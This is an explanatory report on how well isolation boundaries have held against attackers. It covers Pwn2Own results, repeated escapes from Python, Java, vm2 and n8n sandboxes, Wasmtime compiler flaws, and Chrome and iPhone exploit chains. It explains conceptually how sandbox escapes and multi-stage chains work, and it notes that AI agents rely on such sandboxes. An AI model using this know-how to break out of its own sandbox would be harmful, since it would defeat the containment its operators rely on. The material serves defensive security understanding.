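# How well sandboxes, containers and virtual machines have held against skilled attackers

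## What isolation is meant to do and what counts as a failure

Isolation means running code so that it cannot read or change anything outside the space its operator has given it. Web browsers depend on it because nearly every web page includes code written by strangers. Cloud companies depend on it when they rent parts of one server to unrelated customers. More recently, people have also come to depend on it when they run AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use tools over many steps to reach a goal. A sandbox is any arrangement that runs untrusted code with restricted access to the system around it. The isolation boundary is the line that the code inside should not cross, and an escape means gaining access outside that boundary from inside it.

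Software enforces most of these boundaries, with some help from the processor, and software contains mistakes. How well a boundary holds depends largely on how much code an attacker can reach from inside and how many exploitable mistakes remain in it.

### Programs, the kernel and the hardware

By itself, an ordinary program can only calculate and read and write its own memory. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions for every program. To prevent programs from bypassing the kernel, the processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode and everything else in an unprivileged mode, where instructions that control devices or rearrange memory fail.

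A program makes a request to the kernel through a system call. It puts the details, such as a file name or a number of bytes, in an agreed place and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to privileged mode and runs kernel code, which reads the details, checks that the program has permission, carries out the request and returns the result.

A program chooses every detail of the requests it makes to the kernel, and the kernel code that interprets those details has full power over the machine. If the kernel's programmers overlooked a case, such as a negative length or a file that disappears halfway through, a program that triggers that case may get the kernel to do something the program could not do directly. A permission check does not prevent this if the mistake is in the check or in code that runs before it. Any code that can make a request can therefore attack whatever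 handles the request. Security engineers call everything an attacker can reach this way, including both code and hardware behaviour, the attack surface.

### The boundaries from inner to outer

The same pattern recurs at every boundary, though the code under attack differs. For most boundaries, the rules of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes, give a usable test of what counts as crossing. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of software flaws and passes them to the software's makers, wrote the version cited here for its May 2026 contest in Berlin.

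The innermost boundary is the language runtime, the software that executes a script in a language such as JavaScript. The attacker controls only the script. For the boundary to hold, the interpreter, the built-in functions and the compiler that turns frequently run parts of the script into machine code must all be correct.

A process sandbox is designed for the case where the runtime has already failed. The attacker controls a process, which is a running program with its own memory, and can execute any instruction in it, but the operating system has removed most of the process's permissions. Everything the process can still reach must be correct, meaning the remaining system calls and the more privileged helper programs that open files or draw on the screen for it. At Pwn2Own Berlin, the prize for taking over the renderer, the process in Google's Chrome browser that interprets a web page,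 was $75,000. The prize for taking over the renderer and escaping the sandbox was $175,000.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host machine, whose kernel they share with everything else running on it. The attacker may have administrator rights inside the container. The boundary holds only if the shared kernel handles every reachable system call correctly and the software that sets up the container makes no mistakes. To win, a contestant had to start inside the container and run code on the host.

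With a virtual machine, the attacker gets an entire simulated computer, kernel included, so flaws in that guest kernel gain the attacker nothing new. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, has to be correct, including the code that simulates network cards, disks and other devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices; it starts fast and exposes little code. In one hacking contest, contestants had to start in the guest and run code in the hypervisor or on the host. For two of the three hypervisors in the contest, they could earn a further $50,000 by continuing into a second virtual machine on the same host, which in a cloud would often belong to another customer.

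Hardware lies beneath all of these. Even if all the software above it is flawless, an attacker can exploit hardware by running ordinary instructions and timing them, or by accessing memory in an unusual pattern. To prevent this, the processor must not leave traces of one program's secrets that another program can measure, and memory chips must keep their contents whatever happens in neighbouring cells. A leak through timing or other physical effects is called a side channel. Contest results provide little evidence about this layer. Entries in Berlin had to end in running code, so a leak alone would not have won, and the rules counted any known processor side channel as an old flaw.

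Attackers do not have to break the boundaries in order. For the Firefox browser, the contest accepted either a sandbox escape or a flaw in the Windows kernel, since whoever controls the kernel can ignore the sandbox. The prizes also do not rank the boundaries by strength. An escape from Docker Engine, which runs containers, was worth $60,000 and one from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was worth $50,000, although a hypervisor normally exposes much less code than a shared kernel. Sponsors can also affect the size of a prize. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026), credited Amazon's cloud division with making a larger reward possible for Firecracker, a microVM system that Amazon develops.

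### Chains, zero-days, n-days and CVEs

Attackers often need more than one flaw. Modern systems block the execution of memory that holds data and randomize the addresses at which programs load, so an attacker may need one flaw to learn an address and another to use it, and may still be inside a sandbox afterward. An exploit is a working attack on a flaw, and an exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence because no single one crosses every boundary. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, describes several chains of three or more flaws. Such chains complicate counting because each adds at least three to a yearly total but gives the attacker one result.

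A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a fix is public. An n-day has a public fix that some systems have not yet installed, so an attacker can study the fix instead of searching for a new flaw. "Zero-day" is used in two ways, so figures that look comparable may measure different things. Charrier and colleagues count only malicious use against real victims. The organisers of Pwn2Own apply the word to flaws that contestants reveal on stage, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. Some flaws belong to both groups. Childs notes that attackers went on to exploit the SharePoint flaws from the 2025 contest.

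A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program runs the catalogue and gives each flaw a unique identifier so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the catalogue holds one record per flaw and covers only publicly disclosed flaws.

### Memory corruption and logic errors

Much of the code that enforces these boundaries, including the major kernels, is written in C or C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. A mistake in doing so can let an attacker change data that the program relies on, which is called memory corruption. Two forms of it are common.

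An out-of-bounds write puts data past the end of the space set aside for it. Suppose a kernel reserves 256 bytes for a name but copies in as many bytes as a program's request specifies. A 300-byte name overwrites the next 44 bytes, and if those bytes record which user the program belongs to, the program may gain administrator rights.

A use-after-free is a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed. According to CIRCL's *CWE-416 Use After Free*, the memory may by then belong to other code, which makes any operation through the old reference invalid. For example, a simulated network card might keep a record of each transfer, including the address of the function to run when the transfer ends. The guest cancels a transfer and the hypervisor frees the record, but a queue still holds a reference to it. New data from the guest then lands in the same memory. When the hypervisor reaches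 the old reference in the queue, it treats the guest's data as the record and runs the code at whatever address the guest has put there.

Memory-safety flaws, mostly of these two forms, made up roughly 35 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025. Use-after-free was especially common in browsers and kernels. Languages that manage memory automatically prevent most of these mistakes, at least in code written in them.

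Protections against memory corruption do nothing about logic errors, where the code works as written but the author got the rule wrong. For example, a helper program might refuse to open anything in a private folder but check only the usual spelling of the folder's name, so a request that reaches the folder by a different path succeeds. This corrupts no memory and causes no crash. Charrier and colleagues observe that vendors have more trouble detecting such flaws, because the software is behaving as designed. Logic errors alone can be enough for an escape. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that one contestant used four of them to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser.

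### Where the evidence comes from

What anyone knows about how boundaries fail comes mainly from four places, and each has a blind spot.

Detected attacks are the most direct evidence because they show what real attackers found worth doing, but they leave out every attack that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues say that their figures cover only detected and disclosed cases. They take the fall in detected browser attacks as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would also reduce the number detected.

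Bug-bounty programmes pay researchers who report flaws privately. They bring in flaws that no attacker has used, but miss flaws that their finders keep or sell to someone who wants to use them. Each programme's terms narrow the sample further. The Zero Day Initiative, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, pays only the first person to report a given flaw, does not buy reports that its staff cannot reproduce, and cannot accept researchers living in five countries, including Iran and North Korea.

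Published vulnerabilities, especially those in the CVE catalogue, form the broadest record and probably the shallowest. An entry shows that a flaw existed, but not that anyone could have used it to escape. The record omits flaws that nobody has found or disclosed, and a system may also have many entries because many people have looked for flaws in it.

Hacking contests provide a working attack in front of witnesses, which the other three often lack. They miss attacks that researchers choose not to bring. They also miss boundaries that an operator has opened by mistake, because targets normally run in their default configuration.

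### How to read a Pwn2Own result

On 12 March 2026, two months before the Berlin contest, the organisers announced 31 targets in ten categories. Each target ran on the latest, fully patched version of its operating system. A contestant had three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour, and for most targets could not intervene once the exploit was running. The flaws had to be new to the vendor and the organisers, though the organisers could accept a known one for less money. Winners handed over the exploit and a written explanation of every flaw it used, and the organisers passed the details to the vendor.

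The vendor then has 90 days to produce a fix, according to Childs in *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (2019) and, for the Berlin flaws, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). That deadline may no longer apply, because Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days for ordinary reports and the organisation's FAQ puts contest flaws on the same schedule.

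A success is strong evidence that the boundary can be crossed, because somebody ran code on the far side of it, on an up-to-date machine, while the organisers watched. The ten minutes cover only running the exploit, which may have taken months to build, so a success doesn't show that the boundary is easy to cross. The organisers record a "collision" when the exploit works but relies on a flaw that the vendor or an earlier contestant had already reported. Collisions earn less, but they count as much as any other success when judging a boundary, because the exploit still worked against a fully patched target.

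A failed attempt shows much less than a successful one. Failures are usually listed as the contestant being unable to get the exploit working in the time allotted, which may mean that the flaw was real but the exploit was unreliable. One team failed this way against the hypervisor VMware ESXi on the last day in Berlin, and Childs reports that another team broke it the same day.

A target that nobody attacks in a contest gives almost no evidence of how secure it is. Childs's published schedule listed no attempts on Chrome, Docker Engine, Firecracker, KVM, Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V or the container software containerd, even though Hyper-V carried the largest prize, $250,000. These six were not necessarily too hard, since researchers may have had better offers elsewhere, and in 2026 the organisers turned some away for lack of slots. According to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an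 AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs said that close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration, which he attributed to researchers using AI tools both to find flaws and to write the paperwork. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that one rejected group had flaws ready for Docker and KVM, though the organisers have not confirmed this. Another rejected researcher reported a Firefox exploit chain directly to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and Childs confirmed that the resulting fix knocked other Firefox entries out of the contest.

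Entry has since become harder. For the next contest, in Cork in October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative stopped registration at 80 entries and required most contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from its bounty programme. If nobody attacks a target under those rules, the reason may only be that the people able to attack it had not earned enough from the programme to qualify.

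## Sandboxes inside programming languages

Many applications run small pieces of user-supplied code, such as formulas and plug-ins. The most efficient way is to run this code in the application's own interpreter, because the two can then exchange data directly without starting a second process. To keep the user's code harmless, the programmers remove or replace dangerous functions, such as the one that opens files. Attackers have repeatedly escaped such sandboxes, usually without corrupting memory.

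Sandboxing code inside languages such as Python and JavaScript is difficult because almost every value is an object, which holds data, functions and references to other objects. Trusted and untrusted code in one interpreter share the same connected objects, and any code that gets a reference to an object can use it. To block a function, the programmers therefore have to remove its name and also make sure that untrusted code cannot reach it through any chain of references.

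In Python, such a chain can start from a piece of text. The text refers to its class, the object that defines what text can do. That class refers to its parent class, which is the common ancestor of every class in the program. Any code can list that ancestor's descendants, including classes that the application loaded for its own use. If one of them can open files, or refers to something that can, the untrusted code can open files without using the name that the programmers removed. Every step uses a normal feature of the language, and debuggers depend on such features.

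### Python: rexec, Bastion and pysandbox

Python once came with two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Their manual page, *Restricted Execution*, compares the arrangement to a padded cell, where the code inside can affect the outside only through interfaces that trusted code provides. Python 2.2 introduced "new-style" classes, which let a program create an object from the type of an existing one. As one contributor explained in the mailing-list thread *recec & Bastion ?*, this let untrusted code get around the rule that gave it read-only access to files.

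In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled Bastion by making it stop with an error. The log message for the change, gvanrossum's *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7* (2003), gives the new classes as the reason. Python 3 removed rexec, according to Python's *rexec*.

A developer called Tav tried to revive the idea with a six-line patch, in a discussion that van Rossum (2009) started. Tav thought that rexec had failed because it relied on classes for protection, and that functions could keep their data private once Python closed two or three leaks. Another developer, Benjamin Peterson, asked whether Python's maintainers wanted to keep guarding against those leaks, and new ones, as the language grew. Van Rossum was willing to let Tav try, partly because the code would run on Google's App Engine, which had its own outer sandbox. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project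 is broken*, recalls that Tav challenged the core developers to break a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes, and that they soon did.

Victor Stinner still thought the idea promising and released a successor, pysandbox, in June 2010. It permitted only approved built-in functions, but *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) explains that it allowed any object attribute not on a list of forbidden ones. That list kept growing. Three months after the release, someone found that untrusted code could alter the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations that allowed this, but almost at once another turned out to have the same effect. In a 2013 security challenge, participants found two more holes in less than a day. An error message quoted lines from files the untrusted code had no permission to read, and an error report provided a path to the trusted code's internal records.

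Stinner then declared pysandbox "broken by design". Its security depended on the whole Python core, and two directories of that core alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. The protections had also made pysandbox nearly useless, because programs could no longer do basic things such as deleting a dictionary entry. Stinner advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

Nick Coghlan agreed, writing in a reply that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure from within (Coghlan 2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*). Fijalkowski (2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*) objected that the sandbox of PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, did work. But PyPy's success would support Stinner's advice, because a separate master process checks every request to the operating system, as Peterson described in 2009. Untrusted code can move freely among Python's objects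 but must still get past that process.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's sandbox checked permissions at the moment of use instead of hiding objects. Browsers once ran applets, small Java programs that came with a web page, and a component called the Security Manager kept them from accessing files and the network. Each sensitive function in Java's library had to call the Security Manager before acting. Mullan (2021) notes in *JEP 411*, a formal proposal to retire the Security Manager, that this was feasible in Java 1.0, when the library had only eight packages.

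The library then grew. Mullan and Buckley count in *JEP 486* over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges briefly. For example, a program without permission to read files can still ask for the local time, so the time code has to use its own permission to read the time-zone file. A forgotten check or a careless use of privilege could let a program escape the sandbox. Mullan adds that some permissions let a program combine several safe operations into an unsafe one. In November 2013, Coghlan cited "the many JVM vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in Java's runtime, as a sign of how hard sandboxing is.

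Oracle removed the browser plug-in that ran applets in 2018. Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021, and nobody has been able to enable it since Java 24. The reasons given in the proposals are that hardly anyone used the Security Manager and that it took a lot of work to maintain, so its removal does not show how often attackers got through. Mullan and Buckley found that most of the few applications that enabled it granted their code every permission. They recommend sandboxing Java code with containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls, which is much the same advice as Stinner's.

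### vm2 and its repeated escapes

The JavaScript library vm2 has the longest public list of failures among these sandboxes. It works with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and keeps untrusted code in the same process as the application. Whenever an object passes between the two, vm2 wraps it in a proxy that checks each operation before carrying it out. One unwrapped object from the application's side can be enough for an escape, because untrusted code can follow references from it to everything else. The maintainers warn in the vm2 documentation that JavaScript offers a great many routes to escape, including error objects and code that runs later than expected.

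Escapes from vm2, a sandbox library for Node.js, turned up early. A GitHub user, Cris, listed eight of them and asked the maintainers to start publishing proper advisories. In spring 2023, four consecutive releases were found to have critical flaws within six weeks, according to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023) and its two later alerts, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* and *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library*.

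That May, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab reported flaws that the maintainers could not fix. vm2's farewell notice, *Discontinued*, mentions an escape so complicated that fixing it "seems impossible". One maintainer explained that Node.js intercepted some calls. As a result, vm2 could not wrap those calls' arguments properly, according to Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026). Development ended on 11 July 2023 with two critical flaws unpatched, as the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* told users at the time.

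People kept using vm2 after the project ended in 2023. HackingPassion, a personal security site, reports about a million downloads a week while nobody maintained the library, and says the project was revived in October 2025. A new critical escape followed in January 2026. By 24 November 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* had 45 entries for that year, against four for 2023. These counts are a rough guide because some of the 45 are lesser faults, such as a way to run past a time limit, and the list omits the two flaws that ended the project. More people may also have been looking for flaws in 2026.

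Several of the entries describe ways around an earlier fix. One series concerns the nesting option, which lets sandboxed code create a second sandbox with settings it chooses. The documentation already described this option as a risk. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, reported that nesting gave untrusted code full control even where the operator had forbidden that code to load any modules. The maintainers made vm2 reject that combination of settings, but two later entries described equivalent settings that the check missed.

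Other escapes appeared because Node.js changed. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) covers one that works only on version 25 of Node.js, and GitLab lists two that need version 26. Peterson raised the same problem about Python in 2009.

The maintainers now expect further bypasses and advise against relying on vm2 for code from complete strangers. One alternative they name is isolated-vm, which gives untrusted code a separate heap, the area of memory where objects live. It uses a feature of V8, the JavaScript engine in both Node.js and Chrome. With separate heaps, the untrusted code no longer shares objects with the program that runs it, but the sandbox still depends on V8 having no memory flaws. Chrome's developers do not trust V8 to be free of such flaws, so they have built another sandbox around its memory.

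### Escapes from n8n

n8n is a platform for automating office work, often with AI models as one of the steps. Its users can write short JavaScript expressions and Python scripts, which n8n inspects before running. It parses the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and rejects or rewrites the dangerous ones. For this to work, the filter's authors must foresee every way of writing something dangerous.

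n8n fixed a critical escape from its expression sandbox, CVE-2025-68613, in December 2025, but its *Security Advisory* soon announced further exploits of the same mechanism. The Hacker News (2026) reports that as many as ten researchers received credit for finding the second flaw, and that Fatih Çelik, who had reported the first, called it "just a bypass for the initial fix". MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* records active exploitation of the first flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026.

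Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, describes two more escapes, one in JavaScript and one in Python. The JavaScript filter did not account for an outdated statement that changes what an ordinary name refers to. Since Python 3.10, certain error objects have carried a reference to the object that caused the error, which reopened a route that the Python filter's developers thought they had closed.

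An attacker needed an account that could create workflows. The damage from a Python escape depended on where the script ran. In n8n's "internal" mode, an escape could give the attacker control of the whole installation. In the recommended "external" mode, the script runs in a separate container, and an attacker needs a second exploit to reach the host. Researchers later found more Python escapes, including those in OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) from May and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) from June. Both of these gave access only to the container that runs the scripts.

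### WebAssembly

WebAssembly also confines code inside a process, and its record is much better. It is a low-level format to which programmers can compile C, Rust and other languages. A WebAssembly program, or module, has its own block of memory and refers to data by position within that block. The runtime keeps every access inside the block, either by checking it explicitly or by placing inaccessible "guard pages" next to the block, so that a stray access stops the program. The module receives no linked objects to explore, and it can affect things outside only by calling functions that the application gives it. If one of those functions opens any file on request, the module can open any file.

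Nearly everything then depends on the runtime applying these rules correctly. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime from the non-profit Bytecode Alliance, has not always done so. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) announced 12 flaws at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical flaws that let code escape the sandbox, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Wasmtime's developers had found 11 of the 12 in three weeks, using AI tools.

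Six of those 11 flaws, including both critical ones, were in the compilers that turn a module into machine code. Three more were in code that passes text between modules. Several of the 11 could only crash the host. Wasmtime is written in Rust, which protects Wasmtime's own code against memory errors but not the machine code that Wasmtime generates.

One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift, the more established of the two compilers. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34971*, the compiled code could calculate an address once to check it and again to use it, and get different results. A module could therefore pass the check and then read or change any of the host's memory. The flaw affected only 64-bit ARM processors, and Julia's *Wasmtime* notes that a protection against processor side channels, on by default, blocked it.

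Researchers had mathematically verified these Cranelift rules, but nobody had updated their model to include the change in version 32 that introduced the bug. Once the developers updated the model, it flagged the bug that the AI tools had found.

Bytecode Alliance also reports that the search brought diminishing returns after the first week and no new security flaws after the second, whereas new flaws have kept turning up in vm2. Only one team with one set of tools did this search, so others may find more. Still, a compiler bug of this kind has a definite fix, while vm2's maintainers have to anticipate every escape route in a language that keeps changing.

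### Languages built around handing over objects

WebAssembly code can use only what it has been given. Some language designers apply the same rule to individual objects, and security researchers call this the object-capability model. In such a language, a function that has not received a file object has no way to obtain one, because it cannot look up a class by name or reach related objects through a value it holds. Java had a sandbox from its first version but did not follow this rule. Any applet could name the class that writes files, and only a permission check prevented the applet from using it.

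Tav took the 2009 design from E, a language built on the object-capability model. The design's quick defeat is weak evidence against E, because Tav was trying to impose the model on Python by hiding attributes one at a time, and Python's designers had deliberately made those attributes easy to reach. The evidence for the model is also thin. In the discussion of vm2's end, one user reported moving successfully to Endo, a set of tools for running JavaScript under object-capability rules, but a successful migration doesn't show that Endo can withstand attackers. Another user cut the sandbox down to two basic kinds of object and found that none of the published escapes still worked. That test covered only known attacks, which were written for a sandbox that exposed far more.

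Python and JavaScript sandboxes that share the application's objects and try to block the dangerous ones have consistently failed, but not all sandboxes inside languages have. WebAssembly is a clear exception so far, though its compilers have had serious flaws. Languages like E are less tested, because far fewer attackers have targeted them than have targeted vm2.

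## Browser sandboxes

Browser makers assume that a malicious page will sometimes take over the engine that runs its scripts, so they split the browser into several processes with different permissions. They do this so that an attacker who controls the process that reads web pages cannot open the user's files or install a program. Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge share most of this design because both build on the open-source project Chromium, and Apple's Safari has a similar design.

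### The processes inside a browser

In Chrome, a renderer process interprets a page's text, images and scripts and lays them out on the screen. This code is large and handles whatever a website sends, so the renderer gets very few permissions. It cannot open files or connect to the network. When a user uploads a photo, the renderer asks the privileged browser process, which also draws the tabs and address bar, to show the file picker. The renderer then receives only the file the user chose.

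The GPU process sends commands to the graphics chip. It needs more permissions than a renderer because it has to load the driver, the manufacturer's software for controlling the chip. Web pages can send the process a lot of work through interfaces such as WebGL, which lets scripts draw three-dimensional graphics.

These processes communicate through a messaging system called Mojo. A message can carry data and handles, which are numbers the operating system issues to represent open files, other processes or other things a program may use. An attacker may have chosen every detail of a message, just as with a system call to a kernel. A compromised renderer can send messages that a working renderer never would.

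Site isolation limits what an attacker gains by taking over a renderer. Chrome once let pages from different websites share a renderer, so an attacker who took it over could read data from all of them. Since 2018 the desktop version has given each site its own renderer, even when one site's page is embedded in another's, and the browser process does not give a renderer another site's cookies. An attacker who takes over a renderer through a malicious page therefore gets little beyond that site's own data. Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, to save memory.

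Safari divides the work similarly. On an iPhone, according to 8kSec's *How Browser Exploits Work*, a UI process draws the tab bar and other controls, and each of the browser's processes runs in its own sandbox. Safari's renderer is called WebContent.

### The sandbox around V8's memory

Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, needs its own protection because the usual defences against memory corruption do little for it. V8 compiles scripts into machine code while a page runs, and it relies on assumptions about the data to make that code fast. If a subtle logic error makes one of those assumptions wrong, the compiled code may treat an ordinary number as a memory address. V8's developers say such errors give attackers powerful ways to corrupt memory. They doubt that even memory tagging, a hardware check that catches many stray accesses, would slow attackers much. But they noticed that nearly all the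 V8 flaws that people find and exploit corrupt memory in the same place, the heap where V8 keeps JavaScript objects.

The V8 heap sandbox is meant to stop an attacker who corrupts memory inside it from reaching the rest of the process. Programs normally refer to data by its full address, so an attacker who can change an address can reach anything in the process. Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* describes how V8 replaces these addresses with two safer kinds of reference. For data inside the sandbox, V8 stores the distance from the sandbox's start. If the sandbox is one terabyte long and the distance has 40 bits, any distance an attacker writes still leads to a location inside the sandbox. For data outside, V8 stores a position in a table that is also outside the sandbox, so an attacker who changes the position can only pick a different entry.

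The designers assume that an attacker can change any memory inside the sandbox at any moment, even while V8 is using it. The trusted code outside has to stay safe even then, which leaves room for mistakes. For example, it might check a length stored inside the sandbox and then read it again after the attacker has changed it.

*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes the V8 heap sandbox as the most widely deployed mechanism of its kind, since it protects every Chromium-based browser and many desktop applications. A typical attack on Chrome through V8 used to need one flaw in V8 and another to leave the process sandbox. According to the slides for the 2024 OffensiveCon talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, attackers now need a flaw in the heap sandbox as well. Google began paying researchers for such flaws in March 2024. The talk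 left open how hard these flaws would be to find.

### From a malicious page to the whole machine

An attack on Chrome that starts with a V8 flaw goes through these stages:

| Flaw the attacker uses | What the attacker gains | What is still intact |
|---|---|---|
| In V8 | Control of memory inside V8's heap sandbox | Heap sandbox, process sandbox, site isolation, kernel |
| In the heap sandbox | The ability to run any code in the renderer | Process sandbox, site isolation, kernel |
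| In a more privileged process, or in the messages to it | Code running in that process | Kernel, and any restrictions on that process |
| In the kernel | Control of the machine | On some devices, extra protections beneath the kernel |

After the second stage, the attacker can run any instruction but still cannot access the user's files. The rest of the attack depends on what the renderer can reach: the system calls it may still make, the browser and GPU processes, and, on Android, some system services.

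What an attacker gains from the third stage depends on which process they get into. On Windows, the browser process has the user's permissions, so an attacker who controls it can read the user's files and start programs without exploiting a kernel flaw. The GPU process has its own restrictions, so an attacker who goes through it usually needs a kernel flaw too. An attacker who can reach a kernel flaw directly from the renderer can skip the third stage.

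### Attacks on Chrome in 2025

Charrier and colleagues describe several ways in which attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox in 2025. The Windows flaw, CVE-2025-2783, arose because Chrome's messaging code did not check properly for one of the few handle values that Windows treats specially. A compromised renderer could therefore obtain handles it should never have had and use them to inject code into more privileged processes.

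On Android, attackers used two chains of three flaws each that went through graphics software. One targeted phones with Qualcomm's Adreno graphics chips. The attackers first exploited a flaw in the renderer, then a use-after-free in Qualcomm's graphics library, which runs inside Chrome's GPU process. A flaw in Qualcomm's kernel driver then got them past the remaining restrictions. The renderer and kernel flaws have identifiers from 2024 and 2023, so the attackers had probably either built the chain well before 2025 or meant it for phones that lacked updates.

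The other chain targeted phones with Mali graphics chips. It also began in the renderer and moved into the GPU process, this time through an out-of-bounds write in the Mali graphics library. Its last step exploited a flaw in the timer code of Android's Linux kernel.

Attackers also found a way to escape Chrome's sandbox on Android through a system service, without using the browser process or the GPU process. A compromised renderer could send the service a malformed object that triggered a use-after-free in the Android Runtime, the software that runs Android apps. The attacker could then run code with system-level privileges. Charrier and colleagues had seen attackers use the same route before, with flaws that already had fixes.

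### Where the boundary lies

Every sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues identified in 2025 depended on a component of a particular operating system or on particular graphics hardware, so none was generic to the browser. They name three earlier escapes that were generic, one with an identifier from 2021 and two with identifiers from 2023.

Chrome's own code also had flaws. Its messaging code mishandled the special Windows values. Two of the graphics flaws involved ANGLE, the part of Chrome that translates a page's graphics commands into a form the device's driver accepts. On Apple devices, ANGLE passed on the wrong size for a block of memory, which led to an out-of-bounds access in the graphics driver. On Mali phones, ANGLE let through a sequence of commands that it should have rejected, and Google fixed the problem by making ANGLE reject it. In all three cases, the flaw arose where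 Chrome passes something from an untrusted page to software that Chrome's developers did not write.

The boundary around a web page includes the browser and every driver, system service and kernel function that the page can reach through the renderer, so the same version of Chrome may be safe on one phone and vulnerable on another. This limits attackers, because an escape through the Adreno library won't work on a phone with a Mali chip. It also makes defence harder, because Google can add a check to ANGLE in a browser update, but a fix for a driver often has to wait for the phone's manufacturer.

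Charrier and colleagues describe only five escapes, and generic flaws have not disappeared. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (May 2026) covers a use-after-free in Mojo that could have let a malicious page escape Chrome's sandbox. INCIBE rated the flaw critical, although Chromium's developers rated it only medium. The entry is evidence that such flaws exist, but it does not report that anyone used this one in an attack.

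### Attacks on iPhones through Safari

Apple has also tried to reduce what a renderer can reach. Beer (2023), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, notes that Apple had recently stopped WebContent, Safari's renderer process, from using graphics hardware directly. Beer was analysing an exploit chain that Google and Amnesty International had caught in targeted attacks in April 2023. Apple had to fix two flaws in response.

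An attacker on an iPhone also faces protections that most computers lack. With pointer authentication, the processor adds a cryptographic signature to certain addresses, so that a program stops if it tries to use one that an attacker has forged. The Page Protection Layer guards the tables that control access to memory, even against an attacker who has taken over the rest of the kernel.

Two collections of exploits that Google made public in March 2026 give the most detailed recent picture of attacks that defeat all this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits, which together make up five full chains. It works on iPhones with iOS versions from 13, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. The exploits divide as follows:

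| Purpose | Exploits in Coruna |
|---|---|
| Read and change memory in WebContent | 5 |
| Get around pointer authentication in WebContent | 5 |
| Escape the WebContent sandbox | 2 |
| Raise privileges, including by attacking the kernel | 6 |
| Get around the Page Protection Layer | 5 |

A full attack on any one version of iOS required four or five of these. The two separate sandbox escapes cover only versions 16.0 to 16.6.1. On other versions, the attackers presumably reached the kernel directly from WebContent and so needed no separate escape, but Google had not finished analyzing the kit.

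DarkSword, the other collection, works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It uses six flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Two are in Safari's JavaScript engine and target different versions of iOS, so an attack on a single phone needed five. After exploiting the JavaScript flaw, the attackers bypassed pointer authentication and then needed two sandbox escapes. TechNadu's *Darksword Exploit Kit Deploying iOS Spyware on iPhones* reports that the first led from WebContent to the GPU process and the second from there to a media playback service. The remaining flaw raised the attackers' privileges further.

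The attackers went through the GPU process, as one would expect after Apple removed WebContent's access to graphics hardware. The change did not stop them, but it probably forced them to find another flaw.

Attackers can use such a chain without the great skill needed to build one. Google first saw parts of Coruna in February 2025, in an attack by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year a criminal group operating from China was using it to steal cryptocurrency. Several attackers also used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One group made a mistake in the script that selects an exploit, so it sent every phone the exploit for iOS 18.7, whatever version the phone was running.

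Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple had fixed all six flaws DarkSword used by iOS 26.3. Coruna also stops running if it detects Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often exploit. The exploits may have failed in Lockdown Mode, or Coruna's developers may have wanted to avoid cautious users who might notice an attack.

### Chrome's zero-days in 2026

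Between 1 January and 10 November 2026, Google fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (ThaiCERT, 2026) counts the same number for all of 2025.

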